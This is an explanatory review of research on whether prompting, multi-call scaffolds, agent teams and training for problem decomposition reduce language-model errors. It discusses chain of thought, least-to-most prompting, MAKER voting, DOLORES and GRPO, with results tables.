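Assuming every word in a list carries the same risk, the formula $p^s$ gives chain of thought an error rate of 4.2% per word on lists of four and 9.1% on lists of twelve. The rates for least-to-most are 1.5% and 2.5%. Longer lists made each word harder under both methods, but much less so when the model handled words one at a time. Most of the remaining mistakes came from dropping or doubling a letter when joining them. A chain-of-thought prompt with eight examples reached only 38.4% accuracy on twelve words, so extra examples don't explain the gap.

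The most striking result came from SCAN, a test in which the model translates commands into sequences of actions, such as "look thrice after jump" into JUMP LOOK LOOK LOOK. On the longest commands, least-to-most prompting scored 99.7% and chain-of-thought prompting scored 16.2%. In seven of least-to-most's 13 failures, the model treated "after" as "and", so it translated both parts correctly but put them in the wrong order.

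On GSM8K the method barely helped, raising overall accuracy from 60.9% to 62.4%. Accuracy rose from 39.1% to 45.2% on problems of five or more steps but fell slightly on two-step problems. Word problems usually lack the obvious places to split that word lists and SCAN commands have. When Zhou and colleagues wrote the split by hand, the model solved almost every GSM8K problem it had previously failed. They conclude that the main difficulty in such problems is finding the right split. The examples also don't carry over between subjects. A prompt that shows how to split maths problems, for instance, does not teach a model to split "Did Aristotle use a laptop?".

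### A separate prompt for each kind of subproblem

In least-to-most prompting, one set of examples has to show the model how to solve every kind of subproblem. *Decomposed Prompting* (Khot, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) instead gives each kind its own prompt. A model call, the decomposer, writes the next sub-question and names the handler that should answer it. A handler can be another prompt, a further decomposition or a program such as a search engine. Conventional software passes each answer back to the decomposer, and the process repeats until the decomposer writes an end marker.

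Suppose the task is to give the first letters of "Jack Ryan", separated by a space. The decomposer sends the name to a handler that splits it into words, sends each word to a handler that picks out its first letter, and sends "J" and "R" to a handler that joins them.

The GPT-3 model in these tests was bad at picking out, say, the third letter of a word, so Khot and colleagues split that subproblem again, into listing the letters with their positions and reading off the one at position 3. The system then stayed close to 100% accurate as the lists of words grew longer than those in the examples. When they wrote the same procedure into a single chain-of-thought prompt, accuracy dropped as the lists grew. Both versions had the same plan, so the benefit here came from the separate prompts.

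One of the largest gains came from changing how answers were extracted, not from better reasoning. Grading programs often search for a number after the words "answer is", so they can miss a correct answer that is phrased another way. A handler that extracted the answer from the finished chain of thought raised GSM8K accuracy from 36% to 50.6%. A prompting method can therefore seem to reduce errors when it has only changed how the model states its final answer.

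### When worked examples get in the way

Since then, developers have trained models on large amounts of step-by-step reasoning. *Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve* (Pushkin, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested what the original prompts add to such models. The researchers ran three models on GSM8K with the question alone, with "Let's think step by step", and with one to sixteen human-written solutions from the GSM8K training set.

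| Model | Question only | "Step by step" | Human examples, best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathstral 7B | 83.8% | 86.1% | 74.2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 88.6% | 90.9% | 87.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67.3% | 81.4% | 80.3% |

Mathstral, which its developer tuned for mathematics, lost almost ten points when the prompt included human-written examples, and Qwen lost one. (The paper reports a loss of about five points for Qwen, but that figure omits Qwen's best few-shot result.) Llama, a general-purpose model, still gained 13 points from examples and 14 from the instruction. It sometimes answered before reasoning, which chain-of-thought prompting was designed to correct.

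Pushkin and colleagues think that examples distract a model that can already reason, because it has to imitate an unfamiliar style and format as well as solve the problem. Their results support this. When the examples were solutions the models had written themselves under the "step by step" instruction, Mathstral reached 85.5% and Qwen 91.6%, close to or slightly above their scores with the instruction alone.

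The paper calls Mathstral "reasoning-specialized", but neither it nor Qwen2.5 is a reasoning model like DeepSeek-R1. The three models tested are small and date from 2024, and GSM8K is an easy test by current standards. The results show that examples help less as maths training improves, but they don't show whether this holds for much larger models or other kinds of task.

### What counts as a direct answer

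To measure what chain of thought adds, researchers compare a model's accuracy when it uses chain of thought with its accuracy when it answers directly. *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought* (Ariel, Hadad and colleagues, 2026) checked how 20 published comparisons obtained their direct answers. In 16 of them, nothing stopped the model from writing out its reasoning anyway.

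They then tested 29 models with downloadable weights and up to 35 billion parameters. In one condition, they asked for step-by-step reasoning. In another, called the requested baseline, they asked for only the final answer. For the forced baseline, they wrote the opening of the answer into the model's reply and let the model generate at most 16 more tokens.

When asked for only the answer, the models wrote more than 16 tokens on 43% of GSM8K questions. Some of the extra text was padding, but 63% of the long answers contained at least one reasoning step. Even when the prompt forbade showing working "under any circumstances", the models gave long answers a third of the time.

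The most accurate model in the study was Qwen4-Max, a commercial flagship, which the researchers ran with its reasoning mode switched off. On competition maths problems from a set called MATH-500, chain of thought improved its accuracy by 2.7 points over the requested baseline and by 16.0 points over the forced one. It had given long answers to 79% of the requests for a bare answer. If long answers are about as accurate as a chain of thought and short ones about as accurate as forced answers, then

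$$\text{gain over requested} \approx (1 - w) \times \text{gain over forced},$$

where $w$ is the share of long answers. For Qwen4-Max this gives 0.21 × 16.0, or about 3.4 points, close to the 2.7 that the researchers measured.

This affects how to interpret the claim that prompting has stopped working on strong models. A gain of 2.7 points means that the instruction adds little because the model mostly reasons without it, not that written reasoning adds little. Pushkin and colleagues let their models reply freely to the bare question, so the 2.3 points that Mathstral and Qwen2.5 gained from "Let's think step by step" also measure only the instruction's effect.

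The baseline also affects which models seem to benefit. Switching between forced and requested answers as the baseline reversed which of two models gained more in about one pair in five. On MATH-500, the gain over forced answers rose by roughly one point for each extra point of a model's accuracy without reasoning, but the gain over requested answers hardly rose. Published reports that chain of thought mainly helps older or weaker models may therefore partly reflect how strong models behave when asked to be brief.

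Forced answers also have a drawback, because starting a model's reply and cutting it short can change how it answers. Ariel and colleagues recommend using the model's behaviour in actual use as the baseline. Neither baseline matches what happens when someone simply types a maths question, because the models in the study answered every GSM8K question at length when given no instruction about showing their working.

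### Which tasks repay the extra tokens

Chain of thought uses a few hundred extra tokens, while splitting a task over several calls can use thousands. *Select-Then-Decompose* compares the two on GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024 without reasoning training. Its multi-call methods include plan-and-execute, in which the model lists the subtasks and then handles each in a separate call. In a graph version, the model also records which subtasks depend on which. In ReAct, the model chooses each subtask after seeing the result of the last.

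The table gives each score with the average number of tokens per problem and shows the highest-scoring multi-call method for each task.

| Task | Direct answer | Chain of thought | Best multi-call method |
|---|---|---|---|
| School maths (GSM8K) | 33.1 (106) | 93.2 (396) | Plan-and-execute: 92.3 (2,443) |
| Competition maths (MATH) | 17.0 (240) | 50.7 (890) | Plan-and-execute: 52.1 (10,521) |
| Programming (HumanEval) | 84.7 (328) | 86.3 (725) | ReAct: 90.1 (3,422) |
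| Story with five trivia answers | 47.0 (497) | 49.8 (591) | Graph: 64.6 (3,432) |
| Multi-hop questions (HotpotQA) | 60.5 (1,349) | 63.0 (1,467) | Graph: 65.5 (6,600) |

In mathematics, chain of thought provided nearly all the benefit. Plan-and-execute scored 1.4 points higher on MATH but used almost twelve times as many tokens, and on GSM8K it scored lower with six times as many. On programming and multi-hop questions, it gained a few points with four to five times as many tokens. Only the stories improved a lot. Plan-and-solve, which had beaten "step by step" on GPT-3, scored slightly below it on every task.

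The story task asks the model for a short story, for example about Harry Potter, that includes the answers to five unrelated trivia questions. Decomposition seems to help because the model finds the answers before it starts on the plot. In one published run, though, the model put all five questions into a single subtask, so the graph had no parallel branches. Even a good split can't correct a fact that the model gets wrong. In the same run, the model answered that David Lloyd George followed Arthur Balfour as British prime minister, when it was Henry Campbell-Bannerman.

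The researchers also varied the size of the model that writes the plan and the model that carries it out, using Qwen2.5 models on MATH. A larger executor helped much more than a larger planner. This looks like the opposite of what Zhou and colleagues found on GSM8K, where splitting the problem correctly was enough. The most likely reason is that GSM8K's school word problems break down into sums the model can do, while the parts of a MATH competition problem may still be hard.

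To save tokens, *Select-Then-Decompose* proposes having the model choose a method for each problem. A further call rates the solution from 0 to 1, and if the rating is below 0.7, the system tries another method, up to three times. On HumanEval, this scored 88.6% with 846 tokens, against 90.1% with 3,422 for ReAct. The rating contributed more than the choice of method, since accuracy without it fell to 86.0%, no better than an ordinary chain of thought. On the five-question stories, where decomposition was worth the extra tokens, the system saved the least and lost the most accuracy, scoring 59.2 against 64.6 for the graph method by itself.

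### What is left for the prompt to do

Models without reasoning training can still gain a lot from being told to write out steps, especially in mathematics. Among the models Ariel and colleagues tested, the third that benefited most gained an average of 56 points on MATH-500 compared with being asked for the answer alone. On HotpotQA, where the answer is in passages supplied with the question, the median gain was only 0.7 points. The instruction also matters when a developer has accidentally suppressed the steps. Showing a model five example questions with answers but no steps cut the share of long answers on GSM8K from 44% to 4%, and an application that demands only a number or a label could well have the same effect.

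The evidence suggests that prompting reasoning models to decompose problems does not reduce errors. Ariel and colleagues cite DeepSeek's report that few-shot prompts consistently made R1 worse, and a 2025 study in which a constrained form of chain-of-thought prompting helped GPT-4o but not GPT-5. The current flagship models of three leading developers reason by default and no longer let users switch reasoning off, so asking them to think step by step is mostly redundant.

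A prompt can still give such a model information about the task that it would not work out for itself. The templates for the hidden-rule games did this for reasoning models, and least-to-most prompting did it for word lists. In both cases, people who already knew a good way to split the task wrote it into the prompt. When nobody knows a good split, as with many of the GSM8K problems, the model has to find one itself, and asking it to make a plan has added little since GPT-3.

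A developer can check whether the instruction is likely to help with a small test: ask the model for a bare answer to 50 questions and count the long replies. On mathematics, this count predicts the model's behaviour on the full test almost perfectly. If nearly all the replies are long, the model is probably reasoning already, so the instruction is less likely to help.

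## Do separate calls and teams of agents make fewer errors than one model?

A scaffold that gives each subproblem its own call can repeat or discard a single step without redoing the rest. On a task with a known procedure, this has let a small model take more than a million steps in a row without a mistake. On many other tasks, dividing the work has made results worse, particularly when the calls form a team of agents that have to share their findings.

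### A million moves without a mistake

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) tested a scaffold called MAKER on the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes at least 1,048,575 moves. MAKER makes separate calls for every move. Each prompt contains the rules, a strategy, the current position of the disks and the previous move. The model replies with the next move and the resulting position, and the scaffold copies that position into the next prompt. No prompt includes the full history, so the model has no long record of earlier mistakes to continue.

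For each move, MAKER sends the model the same prompt repeatedly, counting identical replies as votes, until one answer leads every other by $k$ votes. It discards replies that are badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens, because both problems tend to occur when the model's reasoning has gone wrong.

To see how often the vote succeeds, suppose each reply is right with probability $p$ and all the wrong replies agree with one another, which is the worst case. Take any sequence of votes that ends with the right answer $k$ ahead. Swapping right and wrong votes throughout gives a mirror-image sequence that ends with the wrong answer $k$ ahead. The original has $k$ more right votes than wrong ones, so it is $(p/(1-p))^k$ times as likely as its mirror image. Every winning sequence pairs with a losing one in this way, so the right answer wins the vote with probability

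$$\frac{1}{1 + \left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^k}.$$

If all $s$ steps are equally hard and their errors are independent, the chance of a flawless run is

$$P = \left(1 + \left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^k\right)^{-s}.$$

With $k = 1$ the first reply decides, and the formula reduces to $p^s$. At 99.8% per step, a single reply per move has practically no chance of completing the 20-disk puzzle. A lead of two votes gives about 1.5%. With a lead of three,

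$$P = \left(1 + 0.002004^3\right)^{-1{,}048{,}575} \approx 0.99.$$

The necessary lead grows with the logarithm of the number of steps, so at this accuracy, a task a thousand times longer would need a lead about one vote larger.

Voting is much cheaper on small pieces of a task. Two replies count as votes for the same answer only if they match exactly, and long replies rarely do. According to the cost formula that Meyerson and colleagues derive, a million-step task at 99% accuracy per step costs about twice as much with a hundred steps per call as with one, and more than ten thousand times as much with a thousand.

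Before the full run, they measured the per-step error rates of several models. Small models without reasoning training did about as well as reasoning models, so they chose OpenAI's gpt-4.1-mini, which had the lowest expected cost among the commercial models. In two runs over the same 10,000 sampled steps, it never got the same step wrong twice. With $k = 3$, MAKER then solved the whole puzzle without an error. Three votes settled most moves, but one move took 18 rounds.

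Discarding suspicious replies helped mainly by keeping errors from repeating. Replies longer than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly 10% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for shorter ones, but they were too rare to change the overall error rate much. When a more lenient program repaired badly formatted replies, more steps got two wrong votes in a row than would be expected if errors were independent.

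The experiment shows how reliably a model can carry out a plan, but not whether it can make one, because Meyerson and colleagues supplied the strategy and decided what counted as a step. In effect, they gave MAKER a reference decomposition, and each call needed only a few lines of text to continue from the last.

### When the same step fails every time

Voting helps only if the model gives the right answer more often than any single wrong one. If a model gets a step right 40% of the time and otherwise always makes the same mistake, voting until one answer leads by three votes selects the right answer 23% of the time. Requiring a lead of ten votes reduces this to about 2%.

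Checkers Jumping has steps like this. Pushkin and Abbé tried three scaffolds on it: isolated calls for single moves, the same calls with voting until one answer led by three votes, and their own method, LEAD. The table shows the share of runs that solved the puzzle.

| Model | Checkers per side | Isolated moves | With voting | LEAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 11 | 14% | 76% | 100% |
| o4-mini | 12 | 0% | 16% | 56% |
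| o4-mini | 13 | 0% | 0% | 76% |
| GPT-5.2 | 13 | 0% | 20% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2 | 14 | 36% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2 | 15 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2 | 16 | 4% | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2 | 17 | 0% | 0% | 80% |
| Qwen3-235B | 14 | 0% | 100% | 84% |
| Qwen3-235B | 15 | 0% | 94% | 96% |
| Qwen3-235B | 16 | 0% | 0% | 60% |

These are short tasks by MAKER's standards. The puzzle with 13 checkers a side takes 195 moves, yet o4-mini with voting never solved it. Success rates also don't decline steadily as the puzzle grows. GPT-5.2 with voting always failed with 15 checkers a side and nearly always succeeded with 16, presumably because the larger puzzle happened to contain no position that it consistently got wrong.

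LEAD gives the model more context when its answers for the next move differ. It first prompts the model for the next move in isolation, as many times as there are checkers on each side, and accepts a unanimous answer. Otherwise, it samples runs of eight moves from both the current position and the previous one. It discards runs that contradict the moves already made and counts the others as votes on the next move, until one move leads by three votes.

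This works because a model can fail at a position when a call starts there but succeed when it reaches the same position partway through a run. With 15 checkers a side, GPT-5.2 got its hardest move right half the time when the run started at that move, and every time when the run started two moves earlier. The same effect explains why single-step calls aren't always better. On larger puzzles, GPT-5.2 did better with a simpler scaffold that let it make as many moves as it chose before restarting from the new position than it did with one move per call.

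The extra context uses many more tokens. With 13 checkers a side, o4-mini used about 460,000 tokens per solution with isolated moves, 1.5 million with voting and 7 million with LEAD. LEAD also misses a mistake if all the first answers contain it. This happened so often with GPT-5.2 at 17 checkers and Qwen at 16 that Pushkin and Abbé raised the number of first answers to 70.

Pushkin and Abbé's voting scaffold did not discard suspicious replies, so it did not fully test MAKER. A better voting method may also not be necessary for the hard steps. Most of o4-mini's errors were slips in copying rows of identical checkers, so they suggest that numbering the checkers, like the Hanoi disks, might prevent many of these errors, but they did not try it.

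### What gets lost between agents

In the Tower of Hanoi, the next call needs only the positions of the disks. Few questions can be summarised so completely, and an agent that passes its findings to another may leave out something important.

Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, turn this risk into a general argument. Let $Y$ be the correct answer, $C$ everything in a single model's context, and $M$ the messages that a team derives from that context. Then

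$$I(Y;C) \geq I(Y;M),$$

where $I$ measures how much one quantity reveals about another. Messages made from the context can't reveal more about the answer than the context does. The lowest achievable error rate given $C$ is therefore no higher than the lowest given $M$, because anyone with the full context could write the messages and then do whatever their recipient would have done.

The argument assumes that a model uses its context perfectly. Models overlook relevant passages and are misled by irrelevant ones, so a good summary can help them even though it contains less information. The inequality also doesn't account for the computation needed to get from the information to an answer. Writing out steps improves a model's accuracy without adding any facts, and the same could be true of messages between agents. Experiments are therefore needed to determine whether teams lose more than they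 gain.

Tran and Kiela gave single models and teams the same limit on thinking tokens and tested them on multi-hop questions from the FRAMES test and four-hop questions from MuSiQue. Their sequential team has a planner that lists the steps, workers that carry them out in order and share the token limit, and an aggregator that writes the answer. In their debate team, two agents answer separately and criticise each other's answers before an aggregator decides. The table shows accuracy averaged over four models: Qwen3-30B, a 70-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro.

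| Test | Token limit | One model | Sequential team | Debate team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRAMES | 100 | 31% | 43% | 42% |
| FRAMES | 1,000 | 48% | 45% | 45% |
| FRAMES | 10,000 | 49% | 47% | 49% |
| MuSiQue | 100 | 27% | 30% | 32% |
| MuSiQue | 1,000 | 35% | 31% | 33% |
| MuSiQue | 10,000 | 36% | 31% | 35% |

With a limit of 100 tokens, neither a single model nor a team can do much useful reasoning. Most of the teams' advantage on FRAMES comes from the Gemini models. Models did not have to use all the tokens they were allowed, and Gemini teams wrote more visible reasoning than single Gemini models under the same limit, so extra computation may explain part of their lead. At higher limits, the single model was best or statistically tied with the best, and it usually used fewer tokens. Debate came close, and it often scored a few points higher than the single model on MuSiQue with Gemini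 2.5 Pro.

On 1,175 MuSiQue questions with a limit of 1,000 tokens, Gemini 2.5 Flash alone correctly answered 124 that the sequential team missed, and the team correctly answered 72 that the single model missed. In those 72 cases, the team had considered about twice as many people, places and other named things. In the 124 cases that only the single model got right, the team tended to drift from the question. In 23 of these, the team wrote the correct answer somewhere in its reasoning but failed to return it when combining its work, a kind of error that a single chain of thought is less exposed to.

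To test the assumption about context, Tran and Kiela damaged the text that Qwen3-30B received. The single model led when they masked or randomly replaced 30% of the tokens, but the sequential team led at 70%. Deleting tokens did not produce a lasting reversal. When they added irrelevant sentences on similar topics, the single model stayed ahead throughout. Ordinary documents with some irrelevant material resemble this last case more than they resemble text with most of its words masked or replaced, so the evidence that teams cope better with noise applies mainly to heavily damaged text.

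### Tasks that divide well, and tasks that don't

These questions involved no tools, but an agent often works in a loop, calling a tool such as a search engine, reading the result and deciding what to do next. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team on six such tasks. The comparison covered 260 combinations of model, task and design, with the same tools and similar budgets. The percentages for teams in the table are changes relative to the single agent's score.

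| Task | Single agent | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis (Finance-Agent) | 35% | +81% | +57% |
| Web research (BrowseComp-Plus) | 32% | +9% | −35% |
| Office tasks (Workbench) | 63% | +6% | −11% |
| Command-line tasks (Terminal-Bench) | 34% | +2% | −19% |
| Software repair (SWE-bench Verified) | 52% | −2% | −15% |
| Crafting in Minecraft (PlanCraft) | 57% | −39% | −70% |

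Using multiple agents helped with financial analysis because its parts are largely independent. One agent can read regulatory news while others study company filings and assess the effect on operations, and an orchestrator then combines their findings. A single agent with the same budget tended to work through the sources one at a time and ran out of budget.

PlanCraft tasks are sequential and often short. To craft a wall from diorite, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the blocks into place and crafted the wall. A team assigned one agent to research the recipe, a second to check the inventory and a third to craft. The lookup was instant and every agent could already see the inventory, so only the third agent's job was necessary.

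Coordination takes extra turns, which use up a team's token budget. Single agents averaged 7 turns per task, and teams with an orchestrator averaged about 28. With a total of roughly 4,800 reasoning tokens, the single agent has about 670 tokens per turn and the team has about 170.

Teams whose members worked separately, with no one checking their results, had the lowest average success rate. Kim and colleagues report that these teams amplified errors by a factor of 17.2, and teams with an orchestrator by 4.4. Those figures measure extra work in the agents' logs, though, and the separate teams failed at only about 1.2 times as many tasks as the single agent.

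Sharing a software job between agents can hurt performance even when it doesn't amplify errors much. In Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork*, the computer scientist Diyi Yang says that the best coding agents lose nearly half their capability when they work in pairs. That is a much larger loss than Kim and colleagues found on SWE-bench Verified.

### Do stronger models gain less?

Kim and colleagues also derived a rule that using a team helps if a single agent succeeds on less than about 45% of the tasks and hurts if it succeeds on more. They later published the study in *Nature Machine Intelligence* as *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration*.

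The exact threshold is unreliable because it is the ratio of two uncertain estimates, 0.040 for the effect of adding agents and 0.236 for how quickly that effect shrinks as the single agent improves. The first is not statistically distinguishable from zero, and the second loses statistical significance once the analysis accounts for having only six tasks. Workbench is also an exception to the rule, because the best team improved on single agents that already succeeded 63% of the time. Still, the rule correctly predicted whether the best team would beat the single agent in 15 of 16 combinations of model and task on SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench.

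In *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?*, Yang and Shi (2026) tested the rule on customer service for an airline, a shop and a telephone company. Another model played the customer, who revealed information gradually, and the agent had to follow a written policy. The team consisted of an orchestrator that planned and talked to the customer, an agent that worked with the database, and a policy adviser, all running the same model.

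In the 13 combinations of model and business where the team passed basic technical checks, it did worse than the single agent 12 times and tied once. The average loss in the main analysis was 28 percentage points. The rule predicts that a team will help when the single agent scores below 45%. Single agents were clearly below that level in only two combinations, and the team did worse in both, by 13 and 22 points.

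The team did worse mostly because it ran out of tokens, even though its limit was four times the 75th percentile of single-agent token use. Yang and Shi removed the limit in the three combinations at or below 45%. One team then matched the single agent but used 5.5 times as many tokens, another still scored 10 points lower, and the third, which had already tied, stayed about level.

The team also had a serious design flaw. Only the database agent had the tool definitions, so the orchestrator planned without an exact description of what the tools did. Just 25% of its orders to change the database went through as written. Giving the orchestrator the definitions raised this to 72% in a trial with 18 orders, but Yang and Shi did not repeat the full experiment with the fix.

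They did run a control in which one agent followed a similar planning and reviewing routine within a single context. In the two combinations below 45%, this agent succeeded on 36% and 27% of tasks, the ordinary single agent on 34% and 33%, and the team on 12% and 19%. Planning and reviewing therefore did little harm by themselves. The team's lower success rates came from dividing the work or from hiding the tool definitions, and hiding them is the kind of information loss that Tran and Kiela's argument is about.

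Whether teams help less as models get stronger is unsettled. Comparing the team's gains directly with single-agent scores is misleading, because an unlucky single-agent run lowers that score and makes the team's gain look larger. Yang and Shi avoided this by measuring each model's strength on the other two businesses. They estimated that the team's benefit fell by 0.41 points for each extra point of strength, but the uncertainty ranged from a fall of 1.51 to a rise of 0.68. The result near the threshold also depended on the simulated customer, and the one tie became a 10-point gain for the team when a different model played that part.

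### A scaffold that chooses the split as it goes

The teams in these experiments mostly divided the work the same way for every task. *Deep Reasoning in General Purpose Agents via Structured Meta-Cognition* (2026) provides the strongest evidence for a more flexible scaffold, called DOLORES. For each task, the model writes short pieces of code that can do a calculation directly, send a small question to a model, or start another copy of DOLORES on a harder subproblem.

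In one example, the question is which volleyball court in "the City by the Bay" has had the most tie-breaks. A model call identifies the city as San Francisco, another copy of DOLORES finds the courts, and ordinary code picks the one with the highest count. The prompt includes five to ten such decompositions for each benchmark. The researchers based them on how they would solve similar tasks.

The researchers compared DOLORES with four other scaffolds, including recursive language models, using three models and four benchmarks. DOLORES scored highest in 11 of the 12 combinations and beat the best alternative by an average of 24.8%. The table gives the scores for Qwen3-32B, out of 1, along with the results of removing the example decompositions or replacing them with written advice on how to split a task.

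| Benchmark | Best other scaffold | DOLORES | No examples | Written advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SynthWorlds | 0.281 | 0.346 | 0.041 | 0.036 |
| PhantomWiki | 0.252 | 0.369 | 0.113 | 0.080 |
| DeepSearchQA | 0.230 | 0.241 | 0.139 | 0.117 |
| Oolong-real | 0.077 | 0.132 | 0.036 | 0.033 |

SynthWorlds and PhantomWiki ask multi-hop questions about invented worlds, DeepSearchQA requires research, and Oolong-real requires tracking and counting things in very long documents. Without examples of how to split each kind of task, scores fell by about 70% on average, to well below those of the best other scaffold. Giving the model general advice instead led to slightly lower scores than giving it no guidance. The machinery for splitting tasks was therefore of little use until people supplied the examples.

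DOLORES used 12.9 times as many tokens as the other scaffolds on average. To check whether the extra computation explained its lead, the researchers gave the strongest alternative on each benchmark a similar number of tokens by sampling several answers and taking a majority vote. This changed the alternatives' scores by at most 0.024, and DOLORES stayed ahead on all four benchmarks. Its advantage seems to come from keeping each call small, since its average call used 71% fewer reasoning tokens than a call in the other scaffolds. In the failed runs the researchers examined, the most common problem was that a scaffold stopped early or produced made-up information after putting too much work into one call.

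The researchers compared DOLORES only with other scaffolds, so the results don't show how the same models would do without one. They also ran the comparison on benchmarks for which they had written suitable examples. They acknowledge that DOLORES can't handle a new field that needs very different decompositions unless someone supplies them.

### Where splitting is worth the cost

The case for separate calls is strongest when people already know the steps and each step needs only a little information from earlier ones. MAKER is an extreme example, but working out how to split a problem is often the hard part. Meyerson and colleagues have tried having some agents propose ways to break a problem in two and others vote on the proposals. They call the early results on multiplying long numbers promising. Separate agents also suit tasks with independent parts, such as the financial analysis, because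 the agents don't need to message each other constantly.

Voting adds reliability only if errors vary from one attempt to the next. A developer can check this by running the model twice on the same steps and counting those that go wrong both times. At an error rate of one in 500, independent errors would coincide on about one step in 250,000, so even a few repeats in a sample of thousands suggest that the errors are not independent. The sample can still miss a single step that the model always gets wrong, which would be enough to stop a run.

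Splitting also helps when the material is too long for one call. Some scaffolds in the DOLORES experiments could not run on Oolong-real because the documents exceeded their context limits. When the material fits in one call and the text is mostly sound, the results on FRAMES and MuSiQue favour giving one model the whole budget.

The benefit of teams for weaker models is less certain. Kim and colleagues' results suggest that teams help, but Yang and Shi's two clear tests went against this. The DOLORES paper reports that, with its scaffold, an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model beat every 32-billion-parameter baseline in more than half of the settings, but its published scores show this only on SynthWorlds. On Oolong-real the smaller model fell just short (0.076 against 0.077), and on the other two benchmarks it was well behind.

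## How is a model trained to decompose, and what does the training change?

The DOLORES scaffold worked well only when people had written examples of how to split each kind of task. Training can put that knowledge into the model's weights, so people don't have to supply it with every question. Developers can train a model to imitate splits written by a stronger model, or reward it for correct answers and let it choose how to split the task. They can also train it to write sub-questions that help another model, to answer in one call questions that used to take many, or to manage sub-agents.

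Most studies of these methods compare the trained model with the same model before training. That comparison cannot show whether the training was necessary, because the untrained model might have done just as well with a good prompt or scaffold. Few studies test this possibility, and some of those test it for only part of the system.

### Imitating written splits

In *Divide-or-Conquer?*, Wu, Bai and colleagues (2024) asked which ability is easier to pass from a large model to a small one, splitting a problem or solving it. They expected splitting to be easier to pass on because it takes less knowledge. A model only has to understand the question "Who is older, Messi or Ronaldo?" to split it, but it has to know both ages to answer it.

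The researchers had GPT-3.5 write up to three sub-questions for each training question, without answering them, and fine-tuned Vicuna-13B, a small open model, to write the same sub-questions. They fine-tuned another copy of Vicuna on GPT-3.5's answers. Then they tested different pairs of models, one to split the question and one to solve it, on school maths problems (GSM8K), questions about a passage of text (DROP) and two-hop questions (Bamboogle).

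| Model that splits | Model that solves | GSM8K | DROP | Bamboogle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | GPT-3.5 | 65.1 | 55.7 | 54.4 |
| Vicuna, untrained | GPT-3.5 | 62.9 | 47.1 | 48.8 |
| Vicuna, trained to split | GPT-3.5 | 67.0 | 55.2 | 52.0 |
| GPT-3.5 | Vicuna, untrained | 28.1 | 21.3 | 32.8 |
| GPT-3.5 | Vicuna, trained to solve | 49.0 | 13.4 | 31.2 |

After training, Vicuna split questions about as well as its teacher but solved them much less well, so Wu and colleagues conclude that splitting is easier to pass on than solving. The GSM8K results support this less clearly than the DROP results. On GSM8K, training improved Vicuna's solving by 21 points and its splitting by only 4, so its splits ended up close to the teacher's largely because they started close. On DROP, training to split recovered nearly all of the 8.6 points lost by using the smaller model, while training to solve made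 the results worse. The trained solvers sometimes gave the answer to a sub-question as the answer to the whole question.

Wu and colleagues also trained splitters only on sub-questions that had led GPT-3.5 to the right answer, then tested each on a subject it had not trained on. The splitter trained on maths scored 51.1 on DROP, against 47.1 for untrained Vicuna. The one trained on DROP scored 63.2 on GSM8K, about the same as untrained Vicuna. Changing subject did little harm, but the training brought no benefit on maths. Solvers trained on the other test did far worse, scoring 8.0 on DROP and 11.3 on GSM8K.

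Training Vicuna to split problems also made it worse at solving them. Given the same sub-questions, it answered 28.4% of GSM8K problems correctly before the training and 6.0% after it. It may have learned to respond to everything with more questions. A model trained this way still needs a scaffold and a separate solver, which limits the savings. Using Vicuna cut the cost of splitting GSM8K problems by about 90%, but the total cost fell by only about a sixth because GPT-3.5 still solved them.

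This study does compare training with external decomposition, at least for the splitter. The baseline, in the second row of the table, is untrained Vicuna prompted to write sub-questions. Training added 3 to 8 points.

### Learning from answers that came out right

A model can also learn from its own successful reasoning, as the Self-Taught Reasoner (STaR) did in 2022. The model writes out its reasoning for questions whose answers the researchers know, and they keep the reasoning that reaches the right answer. For the questions it gets wrong, they tell it the answer and ask for reasoning that leads there. They fine-tune the model on everything they have kept and repeat the process with the improved model. People only have to write a few example solutions at the start.

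Reinforcement learning also uses the failed attempts. In its simplest form, the developer adjusts the weights $\theta$ to maximise

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\,[\,r(x,y)\,],$$

where $x$ is a question from the training set, $y$ is a response that the model writes with those weights, and $r$ is the outcome reward, 1 for a right final answer and 0 for a wrong one. The model learns to write steps only because responses with good steps more often end in a right answer.

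DeepSeek used a version called GRPO, in which the model attempts each question several times and a program compares the attempts with one another. If $R_i$ is the reward for attempt $i$, its advantage is

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)}.$$

Suppose a model tries the royal question eight times and gets the right answer, 1820, twice. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right attempt has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.58. Training makes every token in the right attempts more likely, including any mistaken steps, and every token in the wrong attempts less likely. If all eight attempts fail, none is better than average and the model learns nothing from the question.

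DeepSeek tested whether this reward alone could produce a reasoning model by training DeepSeek-R1-Zero with reinforcement learning directly after pre-training, without first showing it worked solutions. According to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), simple rules checked whether the answer was right and the response had the required format. DeepSeek reported that the model's responses grew much longer during training and that it began to revisit earlier steps and try other approaches.

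This is the main evidence that backtracking can arise without anyone teaching it. The reward elicited the habit but may not have created it, since the base model's pre-training data already contained chains of thought, and people who write out mathematics also divide problems into parts and correct themselves. To find out, researchers would have to count how often the base model backtracks and divides problems before reinforcement learning. The evidence for dividing problems is weaker than for backtracking, partly because division is harder to recognise. A phrase such as "wait, that's wrong" signals backtracking, but a model can divide a problem without any such phrase.

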